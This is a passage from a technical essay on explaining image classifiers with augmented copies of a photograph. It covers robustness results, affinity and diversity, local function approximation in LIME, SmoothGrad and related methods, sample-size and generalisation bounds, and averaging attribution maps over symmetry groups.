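| DINOv2 | Random shift, size 1 | Worst shift, size 1 | Random shift, size 9 | Worst shift, size 9 |
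|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |
| Same nearest picture | 84.8% | 62.4% | 74.8% | 26.9% |

The nearest-picture test is strict. Among 1,300 pictures of the same class, two may be almost equally close, so a tiny change in the feature vector can swap them. Such tiny changes are a less plausible explanation for the class figures.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. On about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, its answer changed for 6.2% of the shifted copies and 12.2% of the rotated ones. About 17% of the pictures had at least one shifted copy that changed the answer. Larger models answered more questions correctly but changed their answers no less often. Wani and colleagues assume that these alterations preserve the picture's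 meaning. However, in their shifted copies, pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so if a question asks where something is, the right answer may have changed.

Edits that don't move anything in the image can cause trouble too. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine kinds of everyday editing, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. The models' feature vectors were generally unstable, and classifiers that used them lost accuracy. And a model that is robust to one transformation may not be robust to another. The networks in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) average their feature maps over all positions, which made them more robust to shifts but not to rotation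 or scaling.

### How training changes the neighbourhood

When copies are made with the augmentations used to train the classifier, we cannot easily dismiss a strange output as a reaction to something unfamiliar, because the classifier has processed many images like them. But training also pushed the classifier to give all those copies the same label. If this worked, the probability curve is flat, which is true of the classifier but does little to explain its prediction. A model that relies on the dog's muzzle and a model that relies on the lawn may both have flat curves under shifts and mirror images, in which case we cannot use the curves to distinguish them.

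A network that learned in training to give steady predictions across augmented copies may not do so for the image we want to explain. Azulay and Weiss trained one network on small photographs shrunk and moved about in a black frame, and another on photographs enlarged and cropped. Each network became steadier mainly for the kind of copy it had trained on. They also scored 1,000 ImageNet pictures by how closely each picture's features matched those of the ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the top label for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even though the copies were crops like those in training. Almost all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the face. A photograph of a terrier in the distance is still plausible, but the network has trained on few examples that would teach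 it to give the same label wherever the terrier appears.

As the wide ranges of TrivialAugment showed, an augmentation can suit training and still produce implausible copies. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. They trained a model $m$ without the augmentation in question and defined *affinity* as its change in accuracy when the validation images undergo that augmentation:

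$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \text{accuracy}(m, D_{\text{val}}),$$

where $D'_{\text{val}}$ contains one augmented copy of each image in $D_{\text{val}}$. Zero means that the model does equally well on the copies. One successful recipe for CIFAR-10 rotated half of the pictures by 45 degrees. Its affinity was below −15 percentage points, so the rotated half must have lost more than 30 points on average. Training with it still raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures by more than 2 points.

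They explain such successes with a second quantity, *diversity*, the final training loss when the model trains on the augmented data. A higher loss means the copies are harder to fit. At a given affinity, more diverse augmentations generally produced better classifiers. *DivAug* (2021) applies a measure of diversity to the copies made from a single image and finds some trade-off between diversity and affinity. Much the same trade-off applies to a neighbourhood, because stronger changes reveal more of the model's behaviour, but on images less like those it will be used on.

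Affinity is an incomplete test of plausibility because it detects only changes that lower a model's accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show this with two clouds of points on either side of a decision boundary. Moving both clouds along the boundary changes the data but not the affinity. The measure also requires a model that has not trained on the augmentation. If we computed it on the classifier we want to explain, a good score might only reflect how that classifier was trained.

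Training augmentation can also change which parts of a picture a network uses. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, studied this with EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They trained a baseline without augmentation and three networks for each of seven augmentations, including cropping, blur and colour changes, all from the same starting weights. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they compared the class activation maps of the networks trained with augmentation with the baseline's. A class activation map is an attribution map made from a network's last convolutional layer.

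All seven augmentations improved accuracy, and Dorneles and colleagues judge that the class probabilities stayed fairly close to the baseline's, but the maps differed much more. For every augmentation, the median correlation with the baseline's map was below 0.5, and many pictures had a negative correlation. The maps also overlapped less in their top 5% of pixels than in their top 20%.

Augmentation may not account for the whole difference. The study has no second baseline, trained without augmentation from a different random seed, so we can't tell how much two ordinary networks would have disagreed anyway. The augmented training sets were also twice as large, so those networks received twice as many updates over the same 30 passes through the data. Each map explains its own network's prediction, so when two networks chose different labels, their maps explain different labels. Still, the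 study makes it plausible that a neighbourhood that suits one classifier will suit another badly, even when the two are about equally accurate, so it is worth finding out how a classifier was trained before choosing the copies.

### Checking the copies

Only people can check label preservation without relying on another classifier. They should see the copies without the original, since anyone who has just seen a photo of a dog will recognise the dog in a crop of its ear. Even if 30 random copies all keep their label, the true rate of label changes could still be nearly 10%. People also miss failures of the other two conditions, because they can still name the dog in a picture with black corners and cannot see a one-pixel shift.

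A sweep over strength, the procedure behind a probability curve, can reveal a breaking point, such as the strength at which the maps of Valois and colleagues broke down, but not which condition failed there. A sweep with coarse steps can also miss abrupt changes in the prediction. Shifman and Weiss plot DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" over 32 neighbouring crops of one photograph, and it swings widely within a few pixels. Sweeping one parameter at a time also misses failures that only a combination causes. Let $u$ be the rotation and $v$ the darkening of our photograph, each as a fraction of its range, and suppose the classifier stops answering "dog" when $u + v > 1$. Sweeping either one alone never changes the answer, but half of all random combinations do.

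Checking whether the predictions agree is the easiest test, because it needs only the labels that the classifier returns. But the label can stay the same when the model's internal features change a lot. Wani and colleagues found that pasting text over a picture could move their smallest model's features almost as far as switching to an unrelated picture, even when the answer didn't change. Ordinary shifts moved them much less. To catch a prediction before it changes, they record the *margin*, the difference in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.92 to 0.55, the label is still "dog" but most of the margin is gone. Agreement is also no evidence that a copy meets the other conditions, since a model whose predictions don't change with rotation will give a 6 and a 9 the same label.

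Feature distance detects those hidden changes but has no natural scale. Wani and colleagues therefore compare a picture's distance from its copy with its distances from randomly chosen pictures. For the dog photograph, we might also use its distances from other dog pictures. A large distance doesn't show whether the copy is implausible or the model is unstable, and a small one may only mean that the model learned to ignore the change during training.

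### Keeping the copies that change the prediction

Discarding every copy that the classifier no longer calls "dog", on the assumption that it must have left the class, has the same flaw as filtering by feature distance. It also removes the *decision boundary*, the border between inputs that get different labels, from the neighbourhood.

If we plot $u$ against $v$ for all the rotated and darkened copies, the boundary is a diagonal line, which shows that the prediction fails when rotation and darkness together pass a limit. The clean-up leaves only copies labelled "dog", so a surrogate model fitted to those labels has coefficients that are all zero. The clean-up also makes $u$ and $v$ correlated. We drew them independently, but their correlation among the remaining copies is −0.5, because strongly rotated copies remain only if they are bright. Fitting the surrogate to probabilities instead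 of labels would keep some of the lost information, but only from one side of the boundary.

A changed prediction can be a correction. In tests by Wani and colleagues, rotation turned 390 correct predictions into wrong ones and 262 wrong predictions into correct ones. For shifts, the counts were 694 and 618. If the classifier had labelled our dog a wolf, discarding the copies that changed its prediction would remove every copy it labelled correctly, and those copies are the best evidence of what caused the error.

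We have to discard some copies, such as a crop that shows only lawn. We should decide which ones by looking at the picture with the prediction hidden, and apply the same rule to copies whose prediction held. If we inspected only the copies whose prediction changed, we would excuse some of the classifier's failures but keep its lucky successes. A crop that shows only lawn fails the label check even if the classifier still predicts "dog", but that prediction deserves a separate look because it suggests that the classifier was using the grass.

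## What a neighbourhood can and cannot reveal

For each copy of the dog photograph we keep, we have the parameter settings and the classifier's output. What we can learn from them depends on what varied between copies. If every copy shows both the dog and the lawn, we may learn a good deal about how brightness or tilt affects the output, but little about whether the dog or the lawn produced the score.

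### Explanations as local approximations

Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the classifier in some neighbourhood, even when their inventors had other aims. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, call this *local function approximation*. Let $f$ be the classifier's output, $\mathcal{G}$ a class of simple models, $\xi$ a random change drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ a loss that measures how much $f$ and a simple model $g$ disagree after that change. The explanation of the output at the image $x_0$ is the simple model with the lowest expected loss:

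$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

A loss qualifies only if its expected value is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood. For an augmentation neighbourhood, $\xi$ is the parameter setting $c$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ we draw $c$ from.

Han and colleagues use two losses. Squared error compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$. *Gradient matching* compares their slopes, by taking the squared distance between their gradients, and so it cannot detect a constant difference between the two. With a linear $g$ and a suitable choice of neighbourhood and loss, they recover eight well-known methods:

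| Method | Altered versions of the image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to every pixel | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to every pixel | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | The same noise, shrinking towards zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | All pixels multiplied by one number, uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the number confined ever closer to 1 | Gradient matching |
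| LIME | Parts hidden at random, with more weight on versions close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Parts hidden at random, with most weight on versions that hide almost nothing or almost everything | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One part hidden at a time | Squared error on the drop in output |

The table explains how some attribution maps can disagree and still both be correct, since they use different units. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and a linear model gives it a weight of 4. The methods that add noise return 4, the change in score per unit of pixel value. The masking methods return 2, because setting the pixel to zero lowers the score by 2. Han and colleagues checked this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the regression's weights, while the masking methods, Integrated Gradients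 and Gradient × Input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs.

A neighbourhood can also leave out the inputs that would reveal a pixel's effect. Suppose a score contains the term $\sin(wx)$, where $x$ is the pixel's brightness and $wx = \pi$ in the photograph. Masking the pixel sets $x$ to 0. The term is 0 both before and after, so masking detects no effect. At half the original brightness the term is 1, so a brightness sweep that included that value would detect the effect.

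Some explanation methods do not approximate the function the classifier computes. Guided Backprop depends too little on the model to do so. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose averages Binder and colleagues study, sends the score backwards through the network by modified rules. These rules can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, so an LRP map cannot be an approximation of the function alone. Averaging LRP maps over augmented copies may still be useful, but it does not fit a model whose errors we could measure.

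### No free lunch

If each method approximates the classifier on its own neighbourhood, we might hope that one explanation would be accurate on all of them. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem against this hope. They measure how far the classifier is from the class of simple models by the worst error of the best simple model over the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all inputs:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, x),$$

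where $\ell(f, g, x)$ is the loss at the input $x$. Take any explanation $g^*$ whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in its own neighbourhood. The theorem states that the same image has another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof has four steps:

1. Search all possible inputs for the one where $g^*$ has the largest loss, and call it $x_{\text{adv}}$.
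2. Draw a straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$, and let the new neighbourhood be the uniform distribution along it.
3. The largest loss on this line is the loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$, which is the largest loss of $g^*$ anywhere.
4. The worst error of $g^*$ cannot be smaller than the worst error of the simple model chosen to make that error as small as possible, which is $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

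For example, let $t$ be the tilt of the dog photograph as a fraction of the largest tilt allowed, from −1 to 1, and suppose the score is $6 - 2t^2$. The simple models are straight lines in $t$, with squared-error loss. The tangent at $t = 0$ is the constant 6, and its loss stays below 0.0005 for tilts up to a tenth of the largest allowed. Over the whole range, the line with the smallest worst error is the constant 5, which is never off by more than 1, so $d = 1$. The constant 6 is off by 2 at full tilt, so its loss there is 4. The neighbourhood that runs from no tilt to full tilt therefore satisfies the theorem.

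This second neighbourhood may be of no interest to users of the classifier. For photographs, $x_{\text{adv}}$ can be any array of pixel values, including coloured static, and the points on a straight line between two images are cross-fades, so the guaranteed failure may occur only as the dog fades into static. The theorem also concerns the largest loss, not the average. In the tilt example, the loss of the constant 6 exceeds 1 on only 29% of the line, and in other cases that fraction could be vanishingly small.

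The theorem also does not require $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than $d$. The constant 5 has a largest loss of 1 on the full range of tilts, and its loss cannot exceed 1 on any other neighbourhood within that range, so the theorem describes no trade-off here. When the classifier belongs to the class of simple models, $d$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

An experiment by Han and colleagues is more useful in practice because it compares neighbourhoods that people use. They explained the predictions of a small neural network on the life expectancy data, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering these should hardly change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the masking methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.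 Each group did best on the kind of neighbourhood over which it approximates the network. For the same reason, a deletion score, which is computed by removing pixels, probably favours masking methods. However, the experiment used tables of 20 numbers, not augmented images.

### Dog, grass and brightness

We can see exactly what augmented copies leave open by choosing a classifier whose workings we know. Let $d$ measure how much of the dog an image shows, $g$ how much grass and $b$ how bright it is, with all three equal to 1 in the photograph. The score is

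$$s = 3d + 2g + b,$$

which is 6 for the photograph. Now pretend that we know only the outputs, and fit the surrogate model

$$h = a + \alpha d + \beta g + \gamma b,$$

where $a$ is a constant.

Suppose first that the copies vary only in brightness. Then $d$ and $g$ are 1 in every copy, and the surrogate's error on a copy is $(a + \alpha + \beta - 5) + (\gamma - 1)b$. The expected squared error is

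$$\big[(a + \alpha + \beta - 5) + (\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[b]\big]^2 + (\gamma - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Because brightness varies, this is zero only if $\gamma = 1$ and $a + \alpha + \beta = 5$. The copies have recovered the weight of brightness exactly. They have also shown that everything else adds up to 5, but not how that 5 is divided. Even if we somehow knew that $a = 0$, every split between dog and grass would fit equally well:

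| Dog | Grass | Brightness | Error on the brightness copies | Predicted score with the dog hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | −5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

These surrogates make the same predictions for every brightness copy, but the last column shows that their predictions for the image without the dog differ completely. Adding more brightness copies would not resolve this difference, because each would repeat the same two equations.

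Software will still return one answer. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes LIME's default fit as ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Here that penalty, rather than any evidence from the classifier, determines how the 5 is divided. With $a$ fixed at 0, a very weak penalty would split the 5 into 2.5 for the dog and 2.5 for the grass, since equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. If the fit includes a constant and does not penalise it, the constant absorbs the whole 5, and the dog and the grass both get 0.

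Now suppose we mask the dog, the grass or both, and leave the brightness unchanged. The score is 6 with everything visible, 3 with the dog hidden, 4 with the grass hidden and 1 with both hidden. Hiding the dog always lowers the score by 3 and hiding the grass always lowers it by 2, so the fit gives $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. This time the fit can't separate the effect of the photograph's brightness from a constant that the classifier adds to every image, because the masked copies determine only the sum, $a + \gamma = 1$.

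Each neighbourhood supplies information the other lacks, so combining their equations gives all four values: $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $a = 0$. This relies on the score being a plain sum. If brightness changed how much the dog contributed to the score, we would also need copies in which both varied at once.

### What every copy shares

The same argument applies to any classifier. When we analyse outputs directly, we observe $f(T_c(x))$ as $c$ varies, so we cannot distinguish two classifiers that agree on all the copies, however differently they behave elsewhere. The two models from the beginning, which scored the photograph as $4d$ and $4g$, both return 4 for every copy that leaves the dog and the lawn unchanged. Direct analysis therefore cannot separate the contributions of things that stay constant across the copies.

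In practice, augmentation seldom leaves everything else constant. Removing the colour probably weakens the evidence for grass more than the evidence for a dog, and blurring may do the reverse. Suppose greyscale reduces $d$ to 0.9 and $g$ to 0.5, while a blur reduces them to 0.8 and 0.9. The score then falls by 1.3 for greyscale and by 0.8 for the blur, which gives two equations:

$$0.1\alpha + 0.5\beta = 1.3, \qquad 0.2\alpha + 0.1\beta = 0.8.$$

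Their only solution is $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, so two ordinary augmentations were enough here to separate the dog's contribution from the grass's. But we could solve the equations only because we knew how much each augmentation weakened each kind of evidence. We don't know this for a real network. If we mask the grass instead, we at least know which part of the image is missing.

Li and colleagues give a similar example for real data. Suppose a model's output depends only on a feature $x_1$, but another feature $x_3$ has the same value as $x_1$ in all realistic data. The explanations $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1 + 2x_3$ then fit realistic data equally well. We can find out that the model ignores $x_3$ only by changing $x_3$ without changing $x_1$, which produces an input that never occurs.

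Unrealistic inputs can also make an explanation wrong, as another of their examples shows. The model is $f(x) = x_1 - \beta x_1 x_2^2$. In real data $x_2$ is always 0, so the output equals $x_1$ and the correct weight of $x_1$ is 1. If we add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to both features around the origin and fit a linear model, the weight of $x_1$ is $1 - \beta$. With $\beta = 10$ the weight is −9, so even its sign is wrong for every real input.

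The plausibility of augmented copies therefore has a drawback. A tilted or slightly darker photograph looks real partly because the dog and the lawn are still together. Keeping them together protects us from errors like the −9, but it also prevents us from comparing their separate effects to find out which one the classifier relied on. A photograph of the same dog on sand would look plausible and separate the dog from the lawn, but shifts, rotations and colour changes cannot produce one.

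### Reading a flat response

A flat probability curve is good evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on the parameter we varied, within the range we tried, but it doesn't show what the prediction does depend on. With the score $3d + 2g$, for example, the brightness copies would give $\gamma = 0$, and we still wouldn't know how the 5 is split.

Even the conclusion about the varied parameter needs care, because changes in parts of the score can cancel. Let the score again be $3d + 2g + b$, and suppose a crop cuts off part of the dog, so that $d$ falls to 0.8, while the lawn fills more of the frame and $g$ rises to 1.3. The score is still $2.4 + 2.6 + 1 = 6$, so it is invariant to this crop even though the dog and lawn terms both changed.

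The softmax can flatten a probability curve just as it shrinks the probability's gradient. Halving the brightness lowers the dog's score from 6 to 5.5, but if the only other label has a score of 0, the dog's probability falls only from 0.9975 to 0.9959. Plotting the raw score, or the difference between the top two labels' scores, keeps the change visible.

Finally, a flat curve may add nothing to what we already knew. Günther, Szabados and colleagues propose a test for this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They start with the set of functions that the model might be, given our background knowledge and its prediction for the image, and discard those that are inconsistent with the explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining set has lower *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how closely the functions in a set can match random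 labels.

The AFC network, for example, is invariant to wrapped shifts by design. If we know that, a flat curve under such shifts rules out no functions we hadn't already ruled out, however carefully we measure it, though it would rule out many for an ordinary network. An explanation's value therefore depends partly on what we already knew about the classifier.

### Adding a gradient or a mask at each copy

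So far we have used only the classifier's outputs on the copies. One reply to the argument about shared content is to run another explanation method on each copy. In the toy classifier, the derivatives of $3d + 2g + b$ with respect to $d$, $g$ and $b$ are 3, 2 and 1. Taking them at the brightness copies gives the dog a score of 3 and the grass a score of 2, although neither changed between copies.

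There is no contradiction here, because the gradient at each copy compares the classifier's output with its outputs for images in which the dog, or the grass, differs by an infinitesimal amount. The *effective neighbourhood* therefore contains all the augmented copies and the images immediately around them. Han and colleagues' account supports this reading, because in it an average of gradients is the linear model that minimises the gradient-matching loss over the copies. The average therefore approximates the classifier's slopes at those copies, not just its outputs.

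Integrated Gradients uses a neighbourhood of darkened copies of the image, from black up to full brightness. If we fitted a linear model $w^T x$ to the outputs on these copies, we could determine only the single number $w^T x_0$ and not the 150,528 individual weights, because multiplying the image $x_0$ by $\xi$ gives $w^T(\xi x_0) = \xi\, w^T x_0$. Integrated Gradients instead takes a gradient at each copy, which gives every pixel its own value.

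Valois and colleagues supply the variation differently, and in larger steps, by masking each copy. With 32 augmentations and a grid of 49 regions, their scheme would use $32 \times 50 = 1{,}600$ images, which vary in content as well as in tilt and colour.

Combining masking with brightness changes can uncover effects that separate experiments miss. Suppose the dog adds less to the score in darker copies, and the score is $3db + 2g + 1$. Varying only the brightness gives the scores $3b + 3$. Masking only the original gives $3d + 2g + 1$. The plain sum $3d + 2g + 3b - 2$ fits both sets of results, but it predicts a score of 1.5 for a copy at half brightness with only the dog hidden, when the true score is 3. Masking the dog in every brightness copy reveals the interaction, because hiding it lowers the score by 3 at normal brightness and by 1.5 at half brightness.

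Averaging over the copies would hide this again. The brightness factors that Kharyuk and colleagues used average 1.3. Ignoring the limit on pixel values, the dog's average effect would be $3 \times 1.3 = 3.9$, whereas its effect in the original photograph is 3. The average describes the classifier's behaviour over the whole neighbourhood, which may differ from its behaviour at the image whose prediction we want to explain. We should therefore look at how the effect varies across copies before averaging.

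Running another method also brings in that method's weaknesses. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient at one point is uninformative about a function known only to be differentiable, or known only to lie close to a straight line. Suppose the dog's contribution is $3d + 0.01\sin(1000d)$, a straight line with a tiny ripple. It stays within 0.01 of $3d$, and hiding the dog lowers the score by 3.01, but the slope at $d = 1$ is about 8.6. Averaging gradients can smooth out the ripple only if $d$ varies across the copies. In a hundred brightness copies $d$ is always 1, so the average slope is still about 8.6.

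Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative if we assume that the function changes slowly, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. Their theory concerns tabular data, and they leave image classifiers to future work. Still, the theory gives a reason to check an attribution map with finite changes, such as hiding its highest-ranked regions in several augmented copies.

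Masking the augmented copies also makes the neighbourhood less plausible than the copies alone. A greyed-out dog looks no more natural in a tilted photograph than in an upright one. Augmentation can show whether a masking result holds under different lighting or framing, but separating the dog's effect on the prediction from the grass's still depends on images with parts masked out.

### How many copies are enough

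More copies improve the estimate of any quantity the neighbourhood determines. If the probability of "dog" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the copies, its average has a standard error of about 0.035 over 32 copies and about 0.0035 over 3,200. More copies also guard against overfitting. A linear surrogate with one weight per pixel can normally fit 32 copies perfectly whatever the classifier does, so zero error on those copies doesn't show that the surrogate approximates the classifier well. Han and colleagues recommend dividing the copies into training, validation and test sets, as with any fitted model, and report that they know of no LIME implementation that does so.

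More copies cannot remove the error caused by the surrogate's simplicity. In the earlier example, the score is $6 - 2t^2$ for a tilt $t$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The best straight-line fit is the constant $5\tfrac{1}{3}$, with a mean squared error of about 0.36. Even with unlimited copies, this surrogate would give tilt a weight of zero, although a full tilt in either direction lowers the score by two points.

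Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, keep the two sources of error apart in a formal guarantee. Their inputs consist of on/off features, which could stand for regions being visible or hidden, or for augmentations being applied or skipped. An explanation is a linear function with at most $k$ non-zero weights that must reproduce the model's output exactly at the original input. They consider all the inputs that the explanation scores the same as the original, and measure how far the model's outputs on them differ from the original output. With enough samples, this error is, with high probability, at most

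$$(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k\,(v^* + \varepsilon),$$

where $v^*$ is the lowest fitting error that any permitted explanation achieves on the sample, and $\sigma$ controls how tightly the inputs cluster around the original. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. More samples reduce $\varepsilon$. They do not drive $v^*$ to zero if no permitted linear function fits the model.

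The factor in front shrinks as the neighbourhood becomes more local. With $k = 5$, it is 32 at $\sigma = 0$, where each feature switches with probability one half, and only 1.3 at $\sigma = 3$, where each switches with a probability of about 5%. The guarantee is therefore much stronger close to the original input, but it covers a smaller range of behaviour.

### From one image to others

A thousand copies of one dog photograph are not a thousand dog photographs. Suppose we measure how much a tilt lowers the probability of "dog", and the result varies with a standard deviation $\tau$ between photographs and $\sigma$ between copies of the same photograph. If we use $n$ photographs with $m$ copies each, the variance of the overall average, as an estimate for dog photographs in general, is

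$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}.$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. With 1,000 runs of the classifier, using 1,000 copies of one photograph gives a standard error of 0.2, while using 10 copies of each of 100 photographs gives 0.02. In the first design, we learn almost everything about one photograph but very little about the rest.

Li and colleagues study when explanations do carry over to new data. They consider explainers such as MAPLE, which draw a single finite sample of real inputs and reuse it, with different weights, to fit a simple model $g_{x'}$ around each point $x'$. To test the result, pick a new input $x$, pick a point $x'$ near it, and use the explanation made for $x'$ to predict the model's output at $x$. Li and colleagues call the average squared error of this prediction *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*, although a low value means a good explanation. They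 prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on the sample} + O\big(\rho_S\, \mathcal{R}_S \ln m\big),$$

where $m$ is the size of the sample and $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple models, which usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$.

The remaining quantity, $\rho_S$, is the *disjointedness factor*. It measures how little the neighbourhoods of the sampled inputs overlap. If $p_i$ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the $i$-th input,

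$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\; dx'.$$

When all the neighbourhoods are identical, the square root equals their common density, which integrates to 1, so $\rho_S = 1$. When no two overlap, only one $p_i$ is non-zero at any point, so each of the $m$ neighbourhoods contributes $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $\rho_S = \sqrt{m}$.

With 10,000 inputs, $\rho_S$ therefore lies between 1 and 100. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the extra term in the bound is about 0.01 when the neighbourhoods overlap fully and about 1 when they don't overlap at all. In a simplified case where each neighbourhood covers a hundredth of the data, $\rho_S$ is 10 and the term is about 0.1. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, which tightens the bound, but a simple model usually fits them less well.

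Li and colleagues found both effects in regression problems with few features. At suitable widths, $\rho_S$ grew only about as fast as $m^{0.2}$ without a sharp rise in the fitting error, and the gap between the sample and new data mostly narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. They warn that practical neighbourhoods for images may hardly overlap. The shifted and recoloured copies of one dog photograph will almost never coincide with those of another, so $\rho_S$ is close to $\sqrt{m}$ and the bound becomes trivial. The theorem then cannot guarantee that explanations carry over, although they still might.

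The theorem also guarantees nothing about the explanation of any particular photograph, because it covers only the average over inputs. It assumes that the model and the neighbourhoods were fixed using other data. When explaining a single image, we do not face the difficulty the theorem addresses, because we choose the distribution of the copies and can test a surrogate directly on new ones.

A local explanation is harder to check without access to the classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who receives only a random set of inputs with the model's predictions and explanations for them. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the region it covers, so the amount of data required is roughly inversely proportional to the probability that a random input falls there. That probability is practically zero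 when the region consists of augmented copies of one photograph.

They also give an example in which a region cannot be both large and accurately explained. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with one label on the middle sphere and another on the inner and outer ones. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which is one part in 19,683 in ten dimensions. They expect something similar for photographs, and doubt that the linear model implied by a SmoothGrad map would work on almost any other natural image.

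The auditor's difficulty disappears if we can run the classifier and know which distribution of copies we want. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average label in each input's neighbourhood from a random labelled sample. They show that this can be impossible even when every input's label is known, because the average also depends on how often each input occurs. Estimation gets harder as the number of separate neighbourhoods with conflicting labels grows.

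When we choose a brightness range ourselves, we know how often each brightness factor occurs. We don't know this when the copies are meant to represent how a clinic's scanners or a user's camera really vary. The average over simulated copies can then be wrong however many we run through the classifier, because we can learn how often each variation occurs only from images taken with those devices.

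## Averaging attribution maps over augmented copies

Explaining a hundred augmented copies of the dog photograph gives a hundred attribution maps, each in the frame of its own copy. To average them, we first have to bring them back to the original frame:

1. Choose the label to explain, and keep it for every copy, including any that the classifier labels differently.
2. Run the attribution method on each copy $T_i(x)$ to get a map $A_i$.
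3. Undo the geometric part of $T_i$ on the map. Colour changes move nothing, so maps of recoloured copies already line up.
4. Set $M_i(p) = 1$ if pixel $p$ of the original stayed in the frame in copy $i$, and $M_i(p) = 0$ if it did not.
5. At each pixel, average over the copies that contained it:

$$\bar A(p) = \frac{\sum_i M_i(p)\,\big[T_i^{-1}A_i\big](p)}{\sum_i M_i(p)}.$$

The mask $M_i$ matters near the edges. Suppose the tip of the dog's tail leaves the frame in 30 of the 100 copies and has an attribution of 0.5 in each of the other 70. Counting the missing copies as zeros would give an average of 0.35, while the masked average is 0.5. In a rotated copy, some of the attribution may also fall on the padded corners, which don't correspond to any part of the original image. The average excludes this attribution, but it is worth adding up first, because a large total suggests that the classifier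 reacted to the padding.

The maps should also be on the same scale. Otherwise, a copy whose gradients are ten times as large as the others' will count ten times as much in the average. Scaling every map to the same total prevents this, but it also gives a copy in which the classifier barely detects a dog the same weight as one in which it detects one with full confidence.

*COSE* (2023) and *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation* (2022) align maps in the same way but then measure the distance between them. *COSE* uses the distance to evaluate attribution methods, and the other paper uses it as a penalty in training, so that the network learns to produce matching maps.

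### Averaging over exact symmetries

Mirror images and quarter turns are the easiest copies to align because they need no interpolation. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses six versions of each picture: the original, two mirror images, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Its networks label every pixel, so their outputs are also maps, and the method undoes each flip or rotation before averaging them. The six versions correspond to six of a square's eight symmetries and omit the two diagonal flips, although the paper describes them as covering the square's symmetry group.

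The missing flips matter because a complete group gives the average an exact property. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose averaging explanations over symmetries to make them more invariant. For attribution maps the property we want is equivariance, and a similar argument works. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a group of transformations, so that doing one after another always gives a member of $\mathcal{G}$, and let

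$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \rho_g^{-1}\, e(\rho_g x).$$

For any $h$ in the group,

$$\bar e(\rho_h x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g} \rho_g^{-1}\, e(\rho_{gh} x) = \rho_h\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g} \rho_{gh}^{-1}\, e(\rho_{gh} x) = \rho_h\,\bar e(x).$$

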